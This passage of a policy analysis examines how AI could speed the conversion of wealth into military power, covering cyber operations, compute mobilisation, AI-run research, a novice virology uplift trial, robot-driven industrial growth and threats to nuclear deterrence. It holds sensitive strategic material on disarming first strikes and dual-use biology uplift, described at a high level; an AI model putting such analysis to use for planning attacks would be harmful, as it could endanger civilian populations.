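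NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) forecasts that AI is unlikely to change what hostile actors want but highly likely to make them faster and more efficient. For now, then, a state that redirects an AI service gains something closer to a large staff of competent hackers than to a new kind of weapon. That could still matter a great deal to a state that mainly lacks staff.

### Working out secrets from open sources

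A state can also lose secrets without a break-in. Pruet and colleagues ask whether AI will be able to infer protected information from unprotected information. They distinguish social secrets, such as what ministers said about a war plan, from technological secrets, which concern the physical world.

People were making such inferences long before AI. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that Western journals had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, guessed the reason and wrote to Stalin. In 2018 an Australian student pointed out that a fitness app's public map of users' exercise routes revealed the outlines of military bases. Technological secrets can also get out when someone clever enough rediscovers them. Pruet and colleagues give the example of public-key cryptography, which lets people send coded messages without first sharing a secret key. British intelligence discovered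 it and kept it private for years, until the idea appeared in the open literature.

Statistical methods can predict a surprising amount about human behaviour, and Pruet and colleagues report that AI forecasts world events about as accurately as experts. They suggest that, in an extreme case, AI might roughly reconstruct a private cabinet discussion that nobody had leaked or spied on, but they treat this as an open question and describe no test in which a model recovered a real state secret.

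Even a model's good guesses usually need checking. Suppose a country has 1,000 industrial sites and ten of them hide weapons work. A model that reads only public records correctly flags nine of the ten, but also flags 5 per cent of the other 990, or about 50 sites. Only about 15 per cent of the flagged sites then hide weapons work. The model saves a great deal of work for a state with satellites and agents, which can check 59 sites far more easily than 1,000, but a state without them has little means of finding out which of the 59 hide weapons work.

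Better knowledge of a rival can calm a government that would otherwise fear the worst, but Pruet and colleagues note that it can also encourage military adventures by making victory look certain. They add that an adversary may be unable to see advances made inside a small data centre, so AI could make some secrets easier to keep while exposing others.

### How fast a country can redirect its AI

A state needs computing power every day that it uses AI for military work. A Modern War Institute article on how armies use AI compares a freely available model to a recipe, which each organisation still needs its own kitchen to cook. Pruet and colleagues propose two measures of a country's computing capacity. National Inference Compute is the sustained rate at which a country can produce model output of a given quality. (Inference means running a trained model.) Compute Mobilization Latency is the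 time from a government's decision to use computing capacity for a national purpose until that capacity is running. They do not estimate either figure for any country.

Suppose countries A and B each have enough computing power to do the work of a million people. On the same day, both decide to turn half of it to military and intelligence work. A already has contracts and secure data centres, so it needs a week. B has to pass laws, negotiate with companies and move secret data onto their machines, which takes a year.

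| Length of the contest | Work done for A (person-years) | Work done for B (person-years) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 115,000 | 0 |
| 1 year | 490,000 | 0 |
| 2 years | 990,000 | 500,000 |
| 10 years | 4,990,000 | 4,500,000 |

The two countries have equal National Inference Compute throughout. In a three-month crisis, B would get nothing from its AI even with ten times as much compute, but over ten years it would fall only about a tenth behind A. This assumes B's capacity arrives all at once. If it arrived in steady stages, B would have about 250,000 person-years by the end of the first year, still only half of A's total.

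Compute Mobilization Latency is only the first part of the conversion lag. If a cyber operation takes a month to prepare once the computers are available, A is ready in five weeks and B in thirteen months. The difference hardly matters for a new fighter engine that takes twenty years to develop. B could reduce its latency by signing contracts in advance and rehearsing the switch. This would not require buying chips, so a rival that counted only data centres would miss the change. Access to a foreign model adds to a country's capacity in normal times, but the provider may withdraw it in a crisis.

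### Whether attack or defence gains more

The same model that helps an attacker find flaws in a bank's software can help the bank find and repair them. AISI notes that defenders have reported significant advances in finding vulnerabilities with recent models. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, it also launched an initiative worth over $100 million to secure critical software, according to Epoch AI, a research group. If two rivals used a shared model this way, each would be harder to attack and the balance between them might not change.

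Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe argued in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019) that when both sides invest more, attackers may gain at first and defenders later. Suppose a program has ten flaws, and attacker and defender search for them independently with equally good tools. The attacker gets in by finding one flaw the defender has not repaired. More searching by both sides at first makes this more likely, but it becomes less likely once the defender has found and repaired nearly all the flaws.

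| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | Attacker gets in if the defender installs every repair | Attacker gets in if the defender installs four in five |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 61% | 62% |
| 50% | 94% | 97% |
| 95% | 39% | 92% |
| 99% | 9% | 90% |

Improving both sides' tools helps the attacker when the tools are weak and helps the defender a great deal when they are very strong, but only if the defender installs its repairs. The assumption that the two sides search for flaws independently is probably too pessimistic if they share a model, because it would tend to find the same flaws for both. A defender who used the model first could then repair most of the flaws the attacker was about to find.

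There is little direct evidence on whether attackers or defenders are gaining more. Sceptics point out that GPT-5.5 performed about as well as Mythos Preview on a range of cyber tests, yet its release did not lead to a catastrophe, as Epoch AI reports. The lack of a catastrophe is weak evidence about espionage, since spies try not to be noticed. The rise in attacks reported to the NCSC suggests that attackers have gained in the short run, but victims may also have become more likely to look for signs of AI.

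Cheaper attacks may matter less to great powers than to criminals. In *What Is the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance?* (2017), Rebecca Slayton concluded that Stuxnet, the sabotage of Iran's uranium enrichment plant that most observers attribute to the United States and Israel, very likely cost the attackers much more than the defenders. But she estimated that each side valued success at about a hundred times what it spent, so cost probably had little influence on the decision to attack. In such operations, a state would gain more from AI that found a new way in than from AI that made familiar work cheaper.

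In the year to August 2026, 88 per cent of incidents at large organisations began through four familiar routes, including phishing and the misuse of valid accounts, according to ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’*. Energy companies also still run old systems whose designers never expected them to be online, and engineers may be unable to repair some of them. Haigh advises organisations to deal with vulnerabilities within hours instead of days. A leading country whose power companies take months to do this could lose ground by sharing a model with a rival whose companies take a week, even if both countries receive the same version.

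## AI research and automated factories as sources of weapons

AI research and automated industry take longer than cyber operations to add to a state's military force, but they could add more. An AI model that writes an attack on a computer program can run it and see within seconds whether it works, whereas people have to build and fire a missile the model designs to find out whether it works. Research might produce a weapon the other side cannot counter, and automated factories might make ordinary weapons in numbers it cannot match.

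In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) describe superintelligence (AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental work) as "a way to fast-track all future military innovation". They think it might let a state subdue its rivals without disturbing the nuclear balance, or even overturn that balance. How quickly a state could do either depends on how much of weapons development is mental work.

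### From a research question to a weapon

| Step | What AI could speed up | What still takes physical time |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a problem | Reading the literature, comparing options | Learning from exercises and wars what the forces need |
| Designing | Calculation, software, simulation | Measuring materials whose behaviour nobody can yet predict |
| Building a prototype | Instructions for machines and workers | Making parts, waiting for special alloys or explosives |
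| Testing | Planning tests, analysing results | Firing missiles, flying aircraft, running engines until they fail |
| Buying | Cost estimates, paperwork | Budget votes, contracts, acceptance trials |

Suppose a new missile takes twelve years to develop, with four years spent on mental work that AI could do and eight on building, testing and buying. If AI does the mental work ten times as fast, the missile takes 8.4 years. Even an infinitely fast AI would save less than five more months. Engineers call this Amdahl's law: when one part of a process speeds up, the other parts limit how much faster the whole process can get. Anthropic has a similar problem, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, because its staff cannot review code as fast as its models write it.

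AI would save much more time if better simulations let engineers skip tests. If it also halved the eight years of physical work, the missile would take 4.4 years. The United States has maintained its nuclear weapons without explosive tests since 1992, largely by simulation, but the simulations draw on data from more than a thousand earlier tests. A state that is new to a technology has no such data. China's engine makers, whose engines kept exploding on the test stand, would have gained a great deal from a model that predicted the explosions, but they might have needed data from those explosions to build it.

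Physical tests also give a state's rivals warning, because satellites can detect a missile launch or a new test range. If AI lets the state skip half its tests, its rivals get less warning time.

### How much research AI does now

The best evidence on AI's ability to do research comes from AI companies studying their own work. In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research its Claude models carry out. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that the index uses a scale from Epoch AI, running from AL0 (no AI involved) to AL5 (AI works without human involvement). At AL4, a model completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Anthropic rated 26 per cent of its August research and development as AL4, up from less than 1 per cent in February, and none as AL5. About 30,000 AI agents were working on research and engineering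 at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform.

AI sped up research less than one might infer from these numbers. Anthropic said in August that AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026).

Anthropic compiled the index from its own internal messages and documents, which outsiders cannot check. It also sells the models it was rating. METR (2026) reviewed the claims about automated research in Anthropic's February risk report and judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR thought a survey of how staff used the models provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because people find it hard to answer such questions accurately. It also thought Anthropic had overlooked how much AI could speed up research before automating all of it. Self-reported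 figures could therefore understate the danger as well as exaggerate the progress.

Public tests show that AI is improving rapidly at work that a computer can mark. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* cites CORE-Bench, in which a model must reproduce a published paper's results using its code and data. AI systems succeeded about 20 per cent of the time in 2024 and had nearly mastered the test fifteen months later. But reproducing a result is much easier than deciding what to investigate.

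In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested that harder skill. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers, one about the personas that language models adopt and one about detecting when data no longer resembles what a model learned from. They gave each question to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, 3,000 dollars of model use and additional computing power for experiments. The researchers who had written the two unpublished papers then graded the agent's papers as if reviewing for a leading conference. On a scale of 1 to 6, one got a 2 and the other a 1, both clear rejections.

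The two agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired crashing machines and ran hundreds of experiments. Most of the collaborators Kirgis and colleagues surveyed beforehand had expected them to get stuck on errors. But the agents had poor judgement. One planned 42 hours of open exploration but settled on a method after five. Both rejected promising ideas after small, weak experiments. When AI reviewers criticised the basic design of a study, the agents added caveats instead of changing it. They finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

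Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written the work. They also had their own answers to the same questions. Repeating one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol produced much the same result, so the choice of model does not seem to explain the failure. But newer models may do better. R&D World reports Anthropic's claim that Claude Fable 5.1, released in September 2026, scored 52.6 per cent on a test of scientific work by AI agents, compared with 22.4 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

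If weapons research resembles AI research, current models would help most where engineers have a numerical goal, such as less drag or longer range, and a simulation they trust to measure it. Much of military engineering meets these conditions. The models would help less with inventing a new kind of weapon or recognising that a whole approach has failed. A great power could make up for this by having its own scientists choose the problems and judge the results. However, none of these tests involved weapons or physical experiments.

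Opinion is still divided on whether AI will speed up science in general. Microsoft aims to fit the next 250 years of chemistry and materials science into 25. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan warn that AI might slow science down by making good predictions from wrong theories, which researchers would then keep for longer. Pruet and colleagues, who cite both views, think the case for acceleration is getting stronger, but admit that hardly anyone has measured the effect. They point out that private spending on AI may now exceed the military research budget of nearly every country. A government that could direct even part of that spending would gain a great deal of research capacity without raising its defence budget.

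### A trial with laboratory novices

Gilli and Gilli argued that advanced weapons are hard to copy because much of the skill needed to make them is tacit. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues tested whether AI can pass on this kind of skill in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. In 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, the participants attempted tasks that together resemble the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence. They received safety training and a short course in using AI, but no instruction in the laboratory work.

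Of the participants with AI, 5.2 per cent completed the three core tasks, compared with 6.6 per cent of those without it. A difference that small could easily be chance. The AI group did somewhat better at growing cells, with 69 per cent succeeding compared with 55 per cent, and usually got further through each task before failing. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.4, but the plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean that AI reduced the chance of success, to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

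The trial could easily have missed a real benefit. Hong and colleagues had expected success rates of about 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it, but so few people succeeded that the trial had only about a one in three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The models also date from the middle of 2025, so all of them are now more than a year old, and most sessions took place before GPT-5 came out.

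AI helped novices much more with work done entirely on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to AI raised their accuracy from about 5 per cent to over 17. The contrast fits Gilli and Gilli's argument, since watching someone handle cells seems to teach more than reading about it. But military laboratories don't employ novices. Hong and colleagues found that the models often gave wrong genetic sequences, which an expert would be more likely to catch than a beginner. Their trial is therefore better evidence of what an amateur could do with AI than of what a state could do.

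### Factories that build factories

Mass-producing weapons takes the same steps as in past rearmament, and AI can already help with some of them, such as planning a factory or scheduling its deliveries. AI-controlled robots might eventually take over construction and assembly. Even then, mines and power stations would take time to build, and the armed forces would have to inspect the weapons and learn to use them.

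In *The Industrial Explosion*, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) of the research group Forethought estimate how fast production could grow if robots could build more robots. They expect three stages. In the first, AI directs human workers, perhaps through cameras and earpieces. Output might rise about tenfold as office staff move to manual jobs, and workers and firms become as productive as today's best. In the second, robots replace the workers, and factories full of robots make the parts for more factories. In the third and most speculative stage, atomic-scale machines do the building.

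For the second stage, they estimate the doubling time in two ways. American manufacturing produces goods each year worth about half the value of its buildings and equipment, so it could reproduce itself in about two years if it made nothing else. Better management by AI might cut that to a year or less. They also compare a robot's cost with its earnings. A manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A $100,000 robot that works three times as many hours and is twice as productive would do $240,000 worth of work a year, and so pay for itself in five months. Allowing for the time and cost of building new factories brings this estimate to about a year too.

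Davidson and Hadshar call their paper a rough research note. Its main text suggests an initial doubling time of about a year, but its appendix ends with "a few years". Both methods of estimating the doubling time assume that AI labour is cheap and plentiful, that robots can do any manual job, and that materials do not run short. The world's stock of robots most recently took six years to double.

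They also expect the pace to increase as robots become cheaper to make. They guess from the history of other industries that the stock of robots would double between one and five times before its growth rate doubled. If the growth rate doubled after three doublings of the stock, starting at one doubling a year, the stock would grow eightfold in three years and eightfold again in the next eighteen months.

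A factory that makes breakfast cereal cannot make machine tools, so the total value of manufacturing is a crude guide to how fast industry could copy itself. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) instead uses government tables of what each of 402 American industries buys from the others to calculate the fastest the whole system could grow if robots supplied the labour. He also gets a doubling time of about a year, or 20 months if people consume half the output. The two estimates are only partly independent, because Davidson and Hadshar credit Binder with helping to suggest their factory method.

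Binder's result applies to an economy that is already fully automated. He thinks current AI is not close to the general ability this requires, and that total production would take several years to double even after such AI arrived. Electricity supply would take about four years to double the first time and two years to double again.

Suppose two states each have machines worth 100 units. The first state's machines can copy themselves in a year, and that state puts a tenth of their output into arms. The second state's machines take five years to double. The table shows the arms each state makes in a year, ignoring wear and shortages.

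| Year | Fast state, a tenth to arms | Slow state, a tenth to arms | Slow state, everything to arms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1.5 | 14.9 |
| 2 | 19 | 1.7 | 14.9 |
| 3 | 36 | 1.9 | 14.9 |
| 4 | 69 | 2.2 | 14.9 |
| 5 | 130 | 2.5 | 14.9 |
| Total | 264 | 10 | 74 |

Even if the slow state gives up all growth to arm, the fast state makes more weapons from the second year on. The fast state could also build only civilian machines for four years, with a military burden of zero, and then turn all its output to arms. In the fifth year it would make 1,600 units, six times as many as it would have made in five years of steady arming. No real factory could switch so completely, as Ford's slow start with bombers showed, but a general-purpose robot might switch more easily than a car plant.

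### A fixed share of a growing economy

If automated production grows this fast, a state might dominate the world without conquering anyone. In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Davidson asks whether the leader in AI could produce more than 99 per cent of the world's output. Countries that grow at the same percentage rate keep their relative sizes, so this could not happen with ordinary growth. But if countries invest their output in machines that replace workers, growth may speed up as their economies get larger. Davidson illustrates this with the equation Y(t) = Y₀/(1 − kY₀t), where Y₀ is a country's starting output, t is time and k is a constant. A country's growth rate is then k times its current output, so a country with twice the output has twice the growth rate.

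Suppose world output starts at 100 units, with the leader producing 60 and the rest of the world 40, and the two do not trade. When the leader's output has doubled to 120, the rest of the world's has grown to only 60, and the leader's share is 67 per cent. When the leader's output has grown tenfold to 600, the rest of the world produces 100, and the leader's share is 86 per cent.

If other countries trade with each other, they grow as one large economy, so a leading country needs more than half of world output to outgrow them. The United States has about a quarter. Davidson notes that Britain's share rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and he thinks a similar rise could take the United States to about 70 per cent. No country makes everything it needs, and advanced chips depend on suppliers in many countries, but he expects that a leader might accept a temporary loss of output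 to gain lasting dominance.

Davidson takes more seriously the objection that technology would spread. Laggards can copy what the leader has to discover, and most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States. American AI companies would earn the most by selling their services to those factories, which would then build the new robots abroad. Davidson concludes that a leader could outgrow the world only with a large, well-coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading, and he doubts that this would happen by default. In Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, he and the philosopher Will MacAskill discuss whether an authoritarian state that lost the race to advanced AI could still be the first to build an industry with it. A rival like China, which is much stronger in manufacturing than in AI, might gain the most from a share of AI wealth provided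 as AI services.

Davidson's argument bears on how a leader should pay a rival, though he does not discuss transfers. Suppose the leader has 100 units of machines that can copy themselves in a year, and the rival has none. The leader can pay a fixed 20 units a year or a fifth of its output, in either consumer goods or machines that the rival uses to make more machines.

| Yearly payment | Payment in the sixth year | Rival's share of all machines after five years |
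|---|---|---|
| 20 units of consumer goods | 20 | 0% |
| A fifth of output, in consumer goods | 378 | 0% |
| 20 units of machines | 20 | 19% |
| A fifth of output, in machines | 378 | 41% |

If the leader gives its rival a fixed amount of consumer goods each year, the transfer starts at a fifth of the leader's output and falls below 1 per cent by the sixth year, so the rival would have given up the race for almost nothing. A fixed share of consumer goods keeps its relative value, but the rival still owns no industry and depends on the leader to keep giving. If the leader gives the same share in machines, the rival owns more than half of all machines after seven years, because the machines it already has keep multiplying while new ones arrive. A leader that understood this would be unlikely to agree. Even a fixed number of machines each year leaves the rival with close to a fifth of the total,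 so it can keep its relative position without transfers that grow every year.

Real rivals start with industries of their own, and they can spend money on either consumer goods or machinery. But a promise of "a fifth of AI output" could mean anything from an allowance to eventual industrial supremacy. The faster machines can build more machines, the more it matters which of the two kinds of goods the leader provides.

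### Why production may stay slow

Narayanan and Kapoor argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will transform society over decades, as electricity did. Safety concerns slow adoption most where mistakes can kill people, as with weapons. Both men also co-wrote Kirgis and colleagues' study, whose results fit their view. According to Davidson, most economists do not expect growth to speed up very much even if AI can do all work as well as people.

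Procurement adds further delay. The US Government Accountability Office calculated in 2025 that major American weapons programmes that had yet to deliver anything would take almost twelve years on average to produce a first usable version. Much of that time goes on changing requirements, annual budgets and disputes with contractors, and a better design does little to shorten these delays. Governments can move faster when they feel threatened, as Ukraine did with drones. Pruet and colleagues worry that AI could speed up science so much that discoveries make weapons outdated decades before the programmes to build them end.

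Mineral shortages could also hold back production. China refines about nine tenths of the world's rare earths, which are used in the strong magnets in robots, drones and missiles, and in 2025 it restricted exports of several of them. The International Energy Agency reported in 2021 that major mines had taken more than 16 years on average to go from discovery to production. Binder argues that because mining makes up only about 1 per cent of output, an automated economy could pay far more for minerals and hardly slow down. Davidson and Hadshar add that shortages have never yet capped economic growth, because people found substitutes or better ways to mine. These are good arguments over decades, but over two or three years a factory that runs out of magnets has to stop, even if magnets are a small part of its costs. AI might also help to ease shortages, and Pruet and colleagues mention efforts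 to use it to extract rare earths more efficiently and find alternatives.

Binder also regards a few years of slow adoption as a small delay compared with the uncertainty about when the technology will arrive. He argues that if AI and robots could do 19 of every 20 tasks, people freed from those tasks could do the twentieth, and production could grow twentyfold before it ran out of workers. But this assumes that people can move quickly to the remaining tasks, and clerks who lose their jobs could not quickly fill a shortage of explosives engineers.

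The two camps disagree mainly about when the assumptions behind the arithmetic will hold. Until robots can do most factory work, the sceptics have the better evidence, and a share of AI income will become weapons about as fast as money did in past rearmaments. If robots can eventually do that work, the historical lags of one to three years for simple weapons would be a poor guide, because they come from economies that could not manufacture workers.

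### Signs that the lag is shrinking

The share of code that AI writes is a weak sign of how much it speeds up research, because that share reached about 80 per cent at Anthropic while research there was still less than twice as fast. It would be a stronger sign if experts accepted AI agents' answers to open research questions in repeats of Kirgis and colleagues' test, or if a laboratory trial with current models found a large benefit. In weapons programmes, a leader could track the time from first design to first successful test, and the number of prototypes that fail along the way. A rival that fielded a new engine after a handful of test failures, when its last one had failed dozens of times, would probably have found a way around some of the need for tacit knowledge that used to slow it down.

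In industry, the world's robot stock would start to double every two or three years instead of every six, and a growing share of new robots would go to factories that make robots. Each robot would take fewer hours of human work to make. Orders for machine tools and new power stations would rise well before weapons output, giving the earliest warning. Exercises in which civilian plants switched to military goods would be more worrying, particularly if the switch took only weeks.

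## How nuclear deterrence limits what extra wealth can buy

In the comparison of automated and ordinary factories above, both states put a tenth of their output into arms. Over five years, the fast-growing state made 264 units of arms and its rival made 10. Under the ratio contest function, the rival would have less than a 4 per cent chance of winning a war. But if the rival had nuclear weapons that could survive an attack, the richer state might not dare to invade it.

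Fearon gives North Korea as an example in a chapter of Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025). North Korea has a tiny economy and a population less than half of South Korea's and 2 per cent of China's. Before 1945, such a country would have been nearly helpless against a determined great power unless another great power protected it. Fearon thinks nuclear weapons now make it quite secure against invasion. Other deterrents may also contribute, because North Korea could devastate Seoul with ordinary missiles and has a defence treaty with China. But the enormous American advantage in warheads, soldiers and income has not stopped it from building nuclear bombs.

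A state with second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing an attack, can destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating the enemy's army. Fearon compares wars before nuclear weapons to wrestling matches, which the stronger side tends to win, and conflicts between nuclear powers to auctions, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. A poorer state can outbid a richer one if it cares more about the outcome. The American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, as Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment told the 80,000 Hours podcast, yet the United States has limited leverage over Russia on matters that Russia considers vital.

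On this view, a small share of AI wealth could be enough for security. The United States expects to pay roughly 130 billion dollars for twelve Columbia-class submarines, about 11 billion each, which will carry much of its nuclear force. In the earlier example, China received a trillion dollars of AI income a year. About 1 per cent of that would buy one such submarine a year at American prices, if Chinese shipyards could build them. Once China had enough submarines, further spending would add little to its safety, and the extra weapons the United States bought with its own share would pose little threat to China's survival.

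A deterrent does much less to protect a state's income. If the leader stopped paying after ten years, the rival could hardly threaten to destroy the leader's cities over a missed instalment, because few people would believe it cared that much about the money.

### The last few warheads

Suppose a state relies on 200 nuclear warheads for retaliation. An enemy tries to destroy them in a first strike and to shoot down any that the state still launches. The table shows the average number of warheads that reach their targets and the probability that none does, assuming each warhead's fate is independent of the others'.

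| Share stopped by first strike and defences together | Warheads that arrive, on average | Chance that none arrives |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 20 | Almost zero |
| 99% | 2 | 13% |
| 99.9% | 0.2 | 82% |
| 99.99% | 0.02 | 98% |

Stopping 90 per cent of the warheads would be very hard and would still gain the attacker almost nothing, since the 20 that got through could destroy 20 cities. Improving the interception rate from 99 to 99.9 per cent stops fewer than two more warheads on average, but it raises the attacker's chance of escaping unharmed from 13 to 82 per cent. Even then, the attacker has a nearly one in five risk of losing at least one city.

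The defender can add warheads. To get 20 through again, it would need 2,000 if the attacker stops 99 per cent of them, or 20,000 if the attacker stops 99.9 per cent, which is more than all nine nuclear states have combined. Decoys are cheaper. Suppose the attacker has 198 interceptors that never miss. If the defender launches 200 warheads, 2 get through. If it also launches 200 decoys that look exactly like warheads, 202 objects get through, and about 101 of them are warheads.

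The warheads' fates are linked in practice. Winter-Levy says that one submarine could carry as many as 200 warheads. If the whole force were on a single submarine that the attacker had a 99 per cent chance of sinking, an average of 2 warheads would still survive, but the actual number would be either 0 or 200. Defences can also fail completely. If a system stops 99.9 per cent of warheads when it works, but has a 5 per cent chance of not working at all, the average number of the 200 that get through rises from 0.2 to about 10. An attacker would therefore need excellent weapons and great confidence that the whole system would work.

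### How AI could break deterrence

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who expects the military advantage from superintelligence to be "decisive even against nuclear deterrents". He suggests that better sensors and targeting could greatly improve missile defence, and that robot factories could make thousands of interceptors for every opposing missile. Using many interceptors can make up for poor accuracy, since if each has an even chance of hitting and the misses are independent, ten per warhead stop 99.9 per cent of warheads. With thousands per missile, the defender's 200 decoys would no longer help. This is the most direct way industrial wealth could overcome a nuclear deterrent, although the interceptors would still have to find their targets and get within range.

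Hendrycks and colleagues call an advantage that leaves nuclear deterrents intact "subnuclear dominance", such as one gained from a cyberweapon that could wreck a rival's infrastructure. They call an advantage that also overcomes the deterrents a "strategic monopoly". They list possible routes to a monopoly, including a "transparent ocean" in which submarines cannot hide, AI that locates every mobile missile launcher, and a missile defence that stops any retaliation. Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, add attacks on the networks that carry launch orders.

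To illustrate the danger to submarines, Pruet and colleagues suppose, without predicting it, that AI makes undersea sensing technology advance ten times as fast from 2030. By 2040, the technology would have made a century's worth of progress. Before the last Columbia-class submarine went on its first patrol, sensing would be about fifty years beyond the level planners would have expected when the submarine retired. However, faster research might run into physical limits on what any sensor can detect.

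In the past, states had time to respond to threats to their deterrents. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* considers what might have happened if the United States had had a complete force of intercontinental missiles in the mid-1950s, when the Soviet Union still relied on bombers and had no nuclear submarines. Each side would have been tempted to strike first. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) notes that strategic weapons generally take a very long time to modify, so a state might be unable to keep up with an adversary that used AI to speed up its research. It also suggests that constant innovation could preserve the ability to retaliate, though this would risk a destabilising arms race.

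*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) also argues that a large lead in AI could let one nuclear power disarm another without suffering devastating retaliation. The attacker could combine several imperfect systems. Suppose it destroys 90 per cent of the warheads in a first strike, prevents 90 per cent of the survivors from receiving launch orders, and shoots down 90 per cent of those launched. Together, these systems would stop 99.9 per cent of the warheads. Sceptics therefore need to show more than that each system is imperfect.

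### Why a disarming strike would be hard

Winter-Levy and Lalwani made their case in a 2025 Foreign Affairs article, *The End of Mutual Assured Destruction?*, and explained it on the podcast. AI might find submarines by combining data from sonar, from instruments that detect a steel hull's effect on the earth's magnetic field, and from satellites that look for faint wakes. Underwater drones could patrol continuously. But the search area is tens of millions of square miles, and seawater blocks radar. Sound travels further, but the ocean distorts it. The ocean is also getting noisier while submarines are getting quieter. Nuclear submarines are so hard to detect that they sometimes collide with each other.

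Underwater drones also have limited endurance, and the defender could sabotage sensors in contested waters, jam signals, or play recordings of a submarine through underwater loudspeakers. Russia and China could keep their submarines close to home and guard them with their own sensors. Winter-Levy cites the analyst Tom Stefanick, who expects missile submarines to remain a reliable deterrent for at least 20 years. Fearon relays a colleague's simpler idea of putting missile submarines in large lakes such as Lake Superior or Lake Baikal, where enemy hunters could not reach them.

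The United States was quite good at tracking Soviet submarines between the 1960s and the 1980s, partly because the submarines were noisy and had to pass through the narrow waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain. So a country's submarines can be vulnerable for a time. But to exploit this, an attacker would have to destroy all of the country's submarines, land-based missiles and bombers at about the same time.

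Russia and China also carry missiles on trucks, which can hide under netting, under bridges or in tunnels, and decoys make them harder to find. Fearon cites Edward Geist's *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023), which argues that it may be impossible for any computer to combine all the sensor data needed for a successful first strike. That is a strong claim about future computers, and an attacker may not need a perfect solution if it can afford to bomb every likely hiding place.

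Attacks on command networks might be cheaper. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, say that hackers cannot reach the weapons directly, because the weapons are not on a network, but might attack the systems that transmit launch orders. Fearon suggests isolating those systems more thoroughly from other networks and using random codes on paper. He adds that disabling communications works only temporarily, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons. A frightened state could let machines launch its missiles if contact with its leaders failed. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, cite the Soviet Union's "dead hand" system as a precedent. Automating launches in this way would make a disarming attack harder but an accidental war more likely.

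A state can get around missile defences with weapons that change course unpredictably, or by delivering bombs without missiles. Russia has developed Poseidon, a long-range nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently in part because it worried about American missile defence. Fearon suggests that a state might even smuggle small nuclear devices into an enemy's country, as traffickers smuggle drugs. Ukraine smuggled drones deep into Russia and used them to attack airfields there.

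No attacker could rehearse any of this against the real enemy. Thousands of devices and people would have to perform correctly on the first attempt, and Fearon doubts that even a superintelligent system could reliably estimate the chance of success. Lalwani asks whether a president would believe an AI that claimed to know with certainty where all of China's nuclear weapons were. The summary in *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won’t end nuclear deterrence* adds that leaders would have to fire hundreds of nuclear weapons based on that belief.

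According to Patell and Guest, a forthcoming manuscript by Coates similarly concludes that being the only state with powerful AI would probably not bring a decisive strategic advantage, because too many technical conditions would have to hold at once. If there were five conditions, each with an independent 80 per cent chance of holding, all five would hold only about a third of the time. However, the attacker may have several ways to succeed. For example, a complete missile defence would remove the need to find submarines.

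Sceptics have the better argument if the defender has time to respond, because many countermeasures are old, simple ones that do not require advanced AI, such as more trucks, paper codes and decoys. Their argument is weaker if the defender has a small arsenal and its opponent improves several systems at once within a few years. A share of AI wealth could help such a defender pay for countermeasures. If the leader wants its rival to feel secure enough not to attack, it might welcome some of the rival's military spending, such as on quieter submarines, while objecting to other kinds.

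### Smooth conversion and thresholds

In the bargaining models above, each extra unit of arms slightly raises a state's chance of winning. With nuclear deterrence, extra wealth may instead give a state no decisive advantage until it passes a threshold, and then give it a nearly complete one. In the warhead example, improving from 90 to 99 per cent raises the attacker's chance of escaping unharmed by 13 percentage points, and going from 99 to 99.9 per cent adds another 69.

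A threshold makes AI income harder to share safely. The leader could spend its four fifths on sensors and interceptors for years without visibly changing who would prevail in a crisis, and during that time the rival's fifth would be ample for its security. If the leader then crossed the threshold, the same fifth might no longer be enough to protect the rival. This could happen without any change in the balance between their incomes, so a deal that fixed the shares would give no warning.

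According to Katzke and Futerman (2024) in *The Manhattan Trap*, superintelligence must meet two main conditions to bring a decisive military advantage. It must cause a very rapid or discontinuous leap in military capability, and it must undermine nuclear deterrents. If capabilities improved gradually, other states could build their own systems and keep up. If they could see early that a project would eventually give its owner such an advantage, they could interfere before it was complete.

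### Preventive attack on an imagined threshold

A state can act on a mistaken belief about the threshold. Patell and Guest compare what a state would lose in a preventive conflict with what it would lose if a dominant rival destroyed its sovereignty. If those losses are 20 and 100, the state prefers to attack once it thinks the chance of losing its sovereignty is above 20 per cent.

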